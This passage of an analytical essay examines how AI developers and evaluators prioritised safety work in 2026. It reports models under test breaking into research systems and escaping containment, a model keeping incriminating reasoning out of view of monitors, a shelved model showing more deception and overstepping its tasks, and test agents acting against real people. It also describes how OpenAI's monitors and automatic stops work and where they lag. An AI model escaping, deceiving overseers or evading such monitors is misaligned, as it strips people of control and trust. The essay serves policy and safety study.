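Critics object that people had already acted on the promise. Mowshowitz writes that many relied on it for important decisions, and that the old levels were meant to bind Anthropic even when keeping its word became difficult. These critics argue that people have no reason to trust a company's next commitment if it rewrites the current one as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

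The old policy included the exception for competitors, but only in a footnote. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct it. The exception weakens the claim that Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its rivals did, but it doesn't excuse the company for letting people believe it had. The situation described in the footnote also hadn't arisen when Anthropic gave up the commitment.

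Version 3 may be a better policy than a promise that Anthropic would have broken later, but the people who relied on that promise may still have been misled. The comparison of the two policies also assumes that Anthropic would not have paused, which nobody can now test.

Williams and Freund think that Anthropic could have promised more without risking its position in the race. For example, it could have set minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Outsiders could also have learned from a minimum investment how much of its resources the company is prepared to reserve for safety when other projects compete for them, which the risk ratings don't show.

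## How OpenAI changed its priorities in 2026

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI promises to address each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". A developer that follows this rule can still leave a serious danger unaddressed if it underestimates what a model can do. OpenAI made this mistake in the first half of 2026 and reordered much of its safety work between July and November.

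### What OpenAI left unmonitored

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on models its own staff used and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI considered this work the most dangerous because it could combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI did not monitor all the other training and test runs in which models could use tools.

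OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July, models it was testing compromised some of its own research systems and some at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said that monitoring had not been running because the company underestimated the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

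Leaving some runs unmonitored saves a lot of computing power. Suppose a developer uses 200 units on the runs it considers most dangerous and 300 on other runs with tools. If monitoring adds 20 percent, the figure OpenAI later gave for its new system, the first group needs 40 more units and the second needs 60. Suppose those 60 units cost $6 million a year, and an escape from the second group would do $100 million of damage that monitoring would prevent. Monitoring that group is then worth the cost if the yearly chance of an escape is above 6 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 1 percent will leave those runs unmonitored, and one that puts it at 20 percent will monitor them, so a mistake about the model's abilities can reverse the decision.

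In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the incident and believes they would have prevented it. But the models in July were running with reduced safeguards, because evaluators can't measure the full abilities of a model that refuses dangerous tasks. This made the tests riskier than ordinary use, yet OpenAI's monitoring plan gave them a lower priority.

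### The first pause

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could safely resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a second reason for caution. Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected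 targets when given only a goal.

Unlike the High level, the Critical level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level to work out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical. Anthropic had likewise not waited for proof about Claude Opus 4.

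On 18 August, OpenAI said in a fuller account that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Many other projects involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure computing environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

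This order was sensible because safety researchers produce much of the evidence a company needs before it can resume other work. Making them wait would probably have lengthened the pause for everyone. OpenAI did not say how much computing power the safety projects received or how long the other projects waited.

### What the new monitoring costs

The new monitoring covers every reinforcement learning run and every test that involves tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI had seen this problem when testing a model that could work for long periods,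 and it paused internal use of that model after the incidents.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for a model that can attack computer systems by itself.

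Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use, though the amount varies widely by type of work. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI has not said what share of its total computing power goes to monitored work, so outsiders can't work out how much monitoring adds overall.

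### Releasing a model rated Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had got a perfect score on an existing test of hacking skill. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.

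This conclusion did not stop development or release. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It judged that Astra's safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet the requirements of its framework. In practice, the Critical rating determined how much protection Astra needed and who could use its most dangerous abilities.

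OpenAI planned for the risk that a criminal might use Astra to attack someone and the risk that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. The second could happen inside the company long before release, so safeguards that start on launch day would come too late to prevent harm before then.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests in order to guard against criminals. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, to follow. To guard against unauthorised actions, it added monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools, which OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) comes at "significant compute cost". Models like Astra must now also pass an alignment test before OpenAI's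 staff can use them.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, even some with no obvious connection to security, and that this would happen more often at launch than it ultimately wanted. It was therefore willing to make a new product less useful to reduce a danger it had underestimated a few months earlier.

OpenAI based one test of Astra's behaviour on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a test based on a known failure is a weaker guide to failures nobody has seen yet.

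Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include incriminating information there, although OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on this reasoning, so a model that misbehaved and kept the evidence out of it would weaken two layers of defence.

### A second escape

The security upgrades OpenAI made after July proved insufficient within weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September, a model got out of its restricted training environment, and on 25 September the company announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its newest models.

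The monitoring worked much better than the containment. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. But the automatic stop failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than July's but decided to abandon the training run and start a new one with more alignment measures. The abandoned run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape, but penalties alone had not prevented it.

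OpenAI's rivals faced the same problem. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But when Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, it found three escapes. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. OpenAI has not published a comparable staffing figure, so it is harder to tell how far its priorities changed.

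### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines that would require it to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

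卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI's safety review of training runs should work. The team that wants to train a model makes a case that the run is safe, covering the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to that report. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

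The guidelines differ from the *Preparedness Framework* in two ways that affect triage. The framework's strictest duties begin when a model reaches a capability threshold, whereas the guidelines apply to every frontier run of this kind, so misjudging a model's ability does less damage. Under the framework, an internal group also recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject them, while under the guidelines a single unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. However, the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has a veto.

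OpenAI also shelved a model because of its behaviour. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so developers can't assume that each version will behave better than the last. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October document for the related GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

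The shelving departs further from OpenAI's written priorities than anything else the company did in these months. The framework places deceiving the people who monitor a model in its Research Categories rather than on its main list, and OpenAI had promised little more than further study of the risks in those categories. By September, bad results in that area were enough for OpenAI to cancel a product.

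### New practices without a new framework

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, and in late September that it was working on a framework for its new training rules. It does not appear to have published either by early December. Its list of safety posts from 7 October to 9 November contains no new edition of the *Preparedness Framework*, but it includes Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

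OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the most complete description of current practice. It covers research, use inside the company and public release in turn. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that models now train without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. September's mechanism did not work in an emergency, so this one is a large improvement if it does.

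Arranging safeguards by stage makes it easier to notice work that lacks them, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to address biological weapons or cyberattacks first when both need the same specialists. The April 2025 framework remains the formal policy for that decision. Outsiders can't tell which of the newer practices OpenAI considers binding.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all frontier developers share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI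 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity, like computing power, is only loosely related to danger. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how often they try to escape. The proposal may still help with a problem that no company can solve alone. OpenAI says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost", and a shared rule would put its rivals at the same disadvantage.

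### The dispute over the preparedness team

During the same summer, OpenAI changed who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report on 17 August without first asking OpenAI for comment, and the next day added a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

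The two sides agree that senior staff lead the work on separate areas, including cybersecurity and biological risks. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists or its work now belongs to other teams.

For setting priorities, whether the team was disbanded matters less than whether anyone still compares the risk areas with each other. A specialist in biological weapons is unlikely to argue that their own budget should go to cybersecurity. Jain or the internal group that recommends safeguards under the framework could compare the areas, but OpenAI has not explained how either does it. The reorganisation could make these comparisons better or worse, and a denial that the team was disbanded doesn't show which.

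### Threshold, incident or outside pressure

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it was tightening standards more broadly as models became more capable. The order of events and the scope of the new rules suggest that the incident mattered more than this implies:

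| Change | Could the Critical threshold explain it? | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to research runs that executed code | No, it came before the Astra finding | The Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring for all models at Sol's level | No, OpenAI had rated Sol only High | The Hugging Face incident |
| Extra monitoring and limited access for Astra | Yes | The finding of 7 August |
| September pause | No, OpenAI announced no new threshold | A second escape |
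| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No, the alignment tests decided it | Two escapes in three months |

The two-week training pause is harder to date because OpenAI did not say when it began. The company wrote on 1 September that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure the training systems. In the week OpenAI announced the Astra finding, its staff told a security conference that they had already slowed testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This also suggests that the incident came first and the threshold then reinforced changes already under way.

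Even without the incident, the framework's capability threshold would have required stronger protection for Astra. It probably would not have led OpenAI to monitor less capable models, whose test runs were part of the gap in July. Capability thresholds direct attention to the newest model, so a company also needs a way to notice when it has misjudged an older one.

The evidence for outside pressure is weaker. Fortune points out that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" its development echoes a public letter from safety experts. Lawmakers were also urging developers to slow down (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI announced the September pause hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, but it attributed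 the pause to the escape five days earlier. The disclosure, the escape or both may have prompted the announcement.

Financial incentives make OpenAI's motives harder to judge. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asked whether developers would slow down or let financial ambitions override safety concerns. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and gave up a planned release, which is evidence that it will accept some delay. But it has not published what the delays cost or which projects lost staff and computing power to the new safeguards. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a two-week pause is a serious sacrifice or falls in weeks when engineers needed to rebuild the systems anyway.

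OpenAI has also said little publicly about how it made the original choice. It hasn't disclosed how many runs lacked monitoring before July, or whether anyone at the company had proposed covering them. If nobody had thought of it, OpenAI needed better threat models, but if managers had rejected a proposal because of its cost, the company needed a different way of dividing its budget. Internal records from the spring of 2026 could show which was the case.

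## What outside evaluators test and what they find

A developer's internal records are private, so outsiders have to judge its priorities from the models it releases and the policies it publishes. Some evaluators test the models, while others score the promises in the policies. Evaluators also lack the staff and time to examine everything. If they choose the same risks as the developers, any risk the developers left out may get no scrutiny.

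### What each evaluator is for

The British government's AI Security Institute aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence among the institute's research areas.

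Some of this work covers topics that developers have stopped testing or never tested. In 2025, OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion before release, but the AI Security Institute ran large experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive and published the results in Science. In June 2026, the institute also released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

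The institute's alignment team works on the risk of AI systems doing egregious harm outside human control. As *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes, the team chooses its research by sketching a safety case for a future system, looking for steps in the argument that nobody can yet support, and turning those gaps into research problems. This method doesn't require knowing how likely such harm is, so it is useful for a risk with no precedent.

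The American counterpart, a centre within NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a narrower mandate than the British one. The centre evaluates abilities that may threaten national security and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

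The word "demonstrable" has much the same effect as OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. An evaluator can show that a model finds flaws in software, but can't easily show that a model would escape human control next year. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but the centre's staff must divide their time among many other duties, including assessing foreign models, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and resisting foreign regulation that the centre considers burdensome. In March, NIST (2026) summarised the centre's five focus areas, which concerned the adoption, security and international position of American AI and didn't name any catastrophic risk.

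Access to secret information gives government evaluators a large advantage. OpenAI said it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons risk, partly because research on those weapons is secret. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that includes experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. Such a group could examine risks that a company or charity can't, although the public might never see the results.

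The nonprofit METR and the safety lab Apollo Research specialize more narrowly. METR mainly measures what AI agents can do on their own, especially in software and AI research, and it reviews developers' own risk assessments, as it did with Anthropic's. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people who oversee it. Neither claims to cover every catastrophic risk, so a good result from either is weak evidence about other risks, such as biological weapons.

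### Which models they can examine

Evaluators have to choose which models to test as well as which risks to test for. In its first year, the AI Security Institute focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general abilities of the time, because it expected to learn the most from them. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but like a capability threshold, it can miss an older model whose abilities people have underestimated.

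Tests of the best closed models also give early warning about models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Suppose a hospital network needs eight months to replace vulnerable software after evaluators discover a new hacking ability. It might have finished before criminals could download a model with that ability under the old gap, but would finish at least a month too late under the new one.

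NIST's list of the American centre's recent work features three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. This may be partly because evaluators can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission, but the centre's duty to assess foreign systems explains it equally well. The list is a poor guide to how much testing the centre does for American companies, since the centre may keep those results private.

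An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, and in 2026 it could also need a government's. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, 2026). An American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

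The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. But such a request can affect what an evaluator examines more than any research agenda. If the British institute can't access a model until its release, it can still warn the public about a danger, but too late for the developer to fix it first.

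Outsiders also couldn't see which risks the American government's plans for testing AI put first. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September.

### Tests that are ready, quick and safe

Even an evaluator with early access may have only a short time before release. Suppose a team of four has ten working days, or 40 staff-days. They could run an existing hacking test (5 staff-days), a set of biology questions (5) and a search for deceptive behaviour (20). A study in which beginners try laboratory work with the model's help might take 200. The team would probably learn more about biological weapons from that study than from the questions, but they wouldn't have time to run it, however serious the risk.

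Developing the first test for a new danger costs much more than running an existing test on a new model. Evaluators also share their tools. The AI Security Institute, for example, is publishing parts of its evaluation software, which lets smaller organisations do work they couldn't otherwise afford. This sharing probably also leads them to test the same things, because adapting an existing test costs less than inventing one for a risk that nobody has measured.

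Restricted access can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. An evaluator who sees only the public version of a model may mistake its refusals for a lack of ability. One who can't find out what was in the training data may credit the model with skill when it has memorised the answers. More access helps with both problems, but it also gives more people a chance to leak or steal something dangerous.

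Some methods are also unsettled. NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Some tests have proved dangerous to run. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, far outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. The institute resumed most testing around 1 October.

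The pause seems to have covered most of September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking. It also coincided with the American request to withhold the later models. The institute may have tested Astra before the pause, or used less risky tests. Still, a government evaluator could not run its most demanding hacking tests in the month when they would have been especially useful. The delay was justified to avoid attacking more strangers, but it suggests that evaluators need secure test environments well before the models arrive.

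These pressures help explain why the evaluators' choices overlap. Both governments test hacking and biological or chemical weapons, while the British institute, METR and Apollo all study what AI systems might do without human direction. Developers' frameworks agree on the same three areas. The British institute's work on persuasion and societal resilience is the main exception among the four evaluators. The overlap could exist because these are the worst dangers, or because everyone chose the risks with the best tests.

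### Scoring twelve frameworks

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not why its developer worked on one danger before another. To learn that, evaluators have to read the developer's safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from an adaptation of risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

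Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0 percent if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 percent for a partial treatment, 50 percent for a moderate one and 100 percent for an exemplary one, with a few steps in between. Firm promises score higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 results for consistency.

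In the newest version of the paper, which dates from February 2026 or later, the overall scores run from 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The median is 18 percent. These are the five highest scorers, including the Abu Dhabi company G42:

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
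| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve companies. For example, if one company scored 75 percent on security and 10 percent on audits, and another scored the reverse, both would average 42.5 percent. A company that copied the stronger provisions from each would score 75 percent. The actual ceiling is 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that others have already written. However, even the best existing provisions combined would earn only slightly more than half the marks.

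The scores for identifying and analysing risks are a better guide to how well companies set priorities than the overall ranking, because decisions about which risks matter most fall mainly under those two columns. OpenAI has the highest average across the two, at 30 percent, followed by Meta at 25 percent and Anthropic at 23.5 percent. Anthropic's narrow overall lead comes mostly from governance. The top score for analysing risks is lower than the top score in any other column, which suggests that companies have few good examples to copy there.

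### How the frameworks rank risks

Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they chose those areas. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains how the risks it excludes fail to meet its criteria. Cohere, by contrast, said it excluded nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature.

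Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or routes to harm. xAI, for example, breaks making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company publishes the probability and severity it assigns to its scenarios, so readers can't tell whether a company ranked them or reconstruct the ranking.

Scores for giving priority to the most severe and probable risks range from 0 to 75 percent. Cohere scores highest on this measure, although it has the lowest score overall. Cohere promises to assess the likelihood and severity of possible harms and rates them from low to very high. NVIDIA uses a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't connect it to particular scenarios.

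Cohere's result shows that a high score here isn't evidence that a company ranks risks correctly. Ratings from low to very high have the same faults as a risk matrix, which can put risks in the wrong order. SaferAI's criteria reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process gives good answers. A high score does mean that the company has told the public how it ranks risks, which is useful.

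The companies do worst on having a process to find new kinds of risk, for which all twelve score 10 percent or less. Meta does better on two related criteria because it plans workshops to look for new threats and would build tests for any it found. However, Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss a model that helps with the hardest step and leaves the rest to a person.

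Companies also say very little about how much risk they accept. Meta scores highest on this, at 22 percent. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no company combines a level of harm with a probability. A promise to prevent attacks that kill thousands of people doesn't show whether the company would accept a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. Accepting the higher chance means accepting 10,000 times as many expected deaths, and the choice between them could lead to very different decisions about what to fix first.

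For loss of control, SaferAI looked for processes that would give positive evidence of safety once ordinary safeguards were no longer enough. The median score was 6 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 30 percent. Most companies described research they hoped to do. Only Google DeepMind stated clearly that such evidence depends on assumptions, for example about a model's inclinations.

This low score partly reflects the state of the science, since nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. It would be unfair to mark a company down for not promising such proof. But a company could still say what evidence it would want and what it would do if that evidence didn't arrive in time, and most of the twelve had written neither.

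The frameworks also rarely show who compares one risk with another. No company had a central function to coordinate all its risk management, and only G42 had a management committee dedicated to risk. Anthropic had a senior officer whose duties included making sure its policy had enough resources.

### Promises and conduct

SaferAI scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so its results can be too harsh or too generous. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of overly generous results. The company promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A draft of its framework had also contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published a month after the model came out, no longer included them.

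The method can also miss improvements. OpenAI made its largest safety changes of 2026, such as monitoring every test that involves tools, without publishing a new edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, so a score based only on that document would stay the same. The Anthropic score is out of date because it is for the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind has since added its tracked level for models that might evade human control.

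SaferAI isn't neutral on every question. It discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Some of the people who did the scoring also wrote the standard behind the criteria. Other specialists might give more weight to security than to audits, or weight the four parts unequally. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasons behind each score, so readers can check any score they doubt instead of relying on the total.

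An evaluator's choice of evidence can change how companies rank. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six areas and also covers work outside the frameworks, such as safety research, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. SaferAI says this is because Meta wrote more explicit commitments, while Google more often used phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

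The two results are compatible because Google could do more safety work than Meta and still promise less of it. Conduct is better evidence of how safe a company is today, while written commitments are more useful for predicting what it will do when a safeguard becomes expensive, provided it keeps them. Neither index measures how a company divides its money, staff and computing power among risks, because developers don't publish those figures.

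### How much discretion developers need

Developers have good reasons to keep some discretion over their safeguards. They are writing rules for abilities that don't exist yet, and a safeguard that looks sensible today may be useless for next year's model. A company that has promised to use that safeguard must then waste effort on it or break its promise. Anthropic gave up its fixed lists of controls partly for this reason. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

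The law also gives developers a less admirable reason to avoid firm commitments. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Company lawyers will therefore prefer "may consider" to "will", which could make the published frameworks vaguer just as regulators begin to rely on them.

The critics mainly object to promises to do whatever seems appropriate, which are too vague for a company to break or for anyone to judge in advance whether they would be enough. SaferAI also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, so readers can't easily tell whether the changes reflect new evidence or commercial pressure.

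The argument for discretion is much stronger for choosing safeguards than for ranking risks. A developer may not know which safeguard will work against a future model, but it knows which risks it considered this year, which it left out and roughly how it ranked the rest. It could publish that ranking, with the sensitive details removed, without committing to a safeguard that later proved useless, and it could change the ranking whenever it had a reason to give.

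Independent audits could make it safer to leave decisions to a company's discretion, since an auditor can check what the company does without needing every rule in advance. G42 promised a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a similar review about once a year, but only of procedure, so the reviewers would not have judged whether the company had chosen the right risks.

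An audit is of limited use if the company controls what the public learns from it. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a company can allow far more scrutiny than its framework requires and still decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

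## Severe risks that receive little attention

An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework won't find dangers the framework omits. Outsiders can look for these by comparing the risks experts fear most with the commitments companies have made. A risk counts as neglected if experts judge it severe but few frameworks give it a threshold, an evaluation or a committed safeguard. Biological weapons don't meet this definition, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds, evaluations and safeguards for them.

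The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues reports experts' estimates of the chance that each risk leads to catastrophe by late 2030, which is a rough measure of their concern. A company that leaves a highly rated risk out of its framework may still be working on it elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, leaves some concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. But its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which several of the omitted risks could cause.

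| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Apparent reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18%, or 11% with precautions | No threshold, but recommends limits on insiders | No category | No threshold | No agreed test; partly a matter for governments |
| Failures among many agents | Above 5% with precautions | No threshold | No category | No threshold | Tests usually examine one model at a time |
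| Inequality and unemployment | 11% with precautions | No threshold | No category | No threshold | Gradual; a matter for governments |
| Environmental harm | 17%, or 12% with precautions | No threshold | No category | No threshold | Depends on data centres, not on what a model can do |
| Loss of human agency | Above 5% with precautions | No threshold | No category | No threshold | Gradual and hard to measure |
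| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 21%, or 12% with precautions, for all weapons and cyberattacks together | Dropped in February 2026 | Research Category | Part of the CBRN threshold | Secrecy and physical barriers |
| Combinations of risks | No estimate | Partly, through automated research | Partly, through self-improvement | Partly, through automated research | Each area has its own tests |

Where there are two figures, the first applies if nobody takes new measures against AI risks. The 17 percent for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade news article about the survey. The last column is partly inference, because companies seldom explain what they leave out.

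A company could defend giving a severe risk little attention by arguing that governments are better placed to act on it, that nobody can measure it, that people could reverse the harm, or that a general safeguard already covers the risk.

### Concentration of power

Power centralisation was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5 percent of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent). But their 18 percent estimate covers very different outcomes. On the survey's scale for damage to democracy, an authoritarian takeover is only "severe", while a global collapse of democracy or lasting authoritarian rule is "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes at the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to one million.

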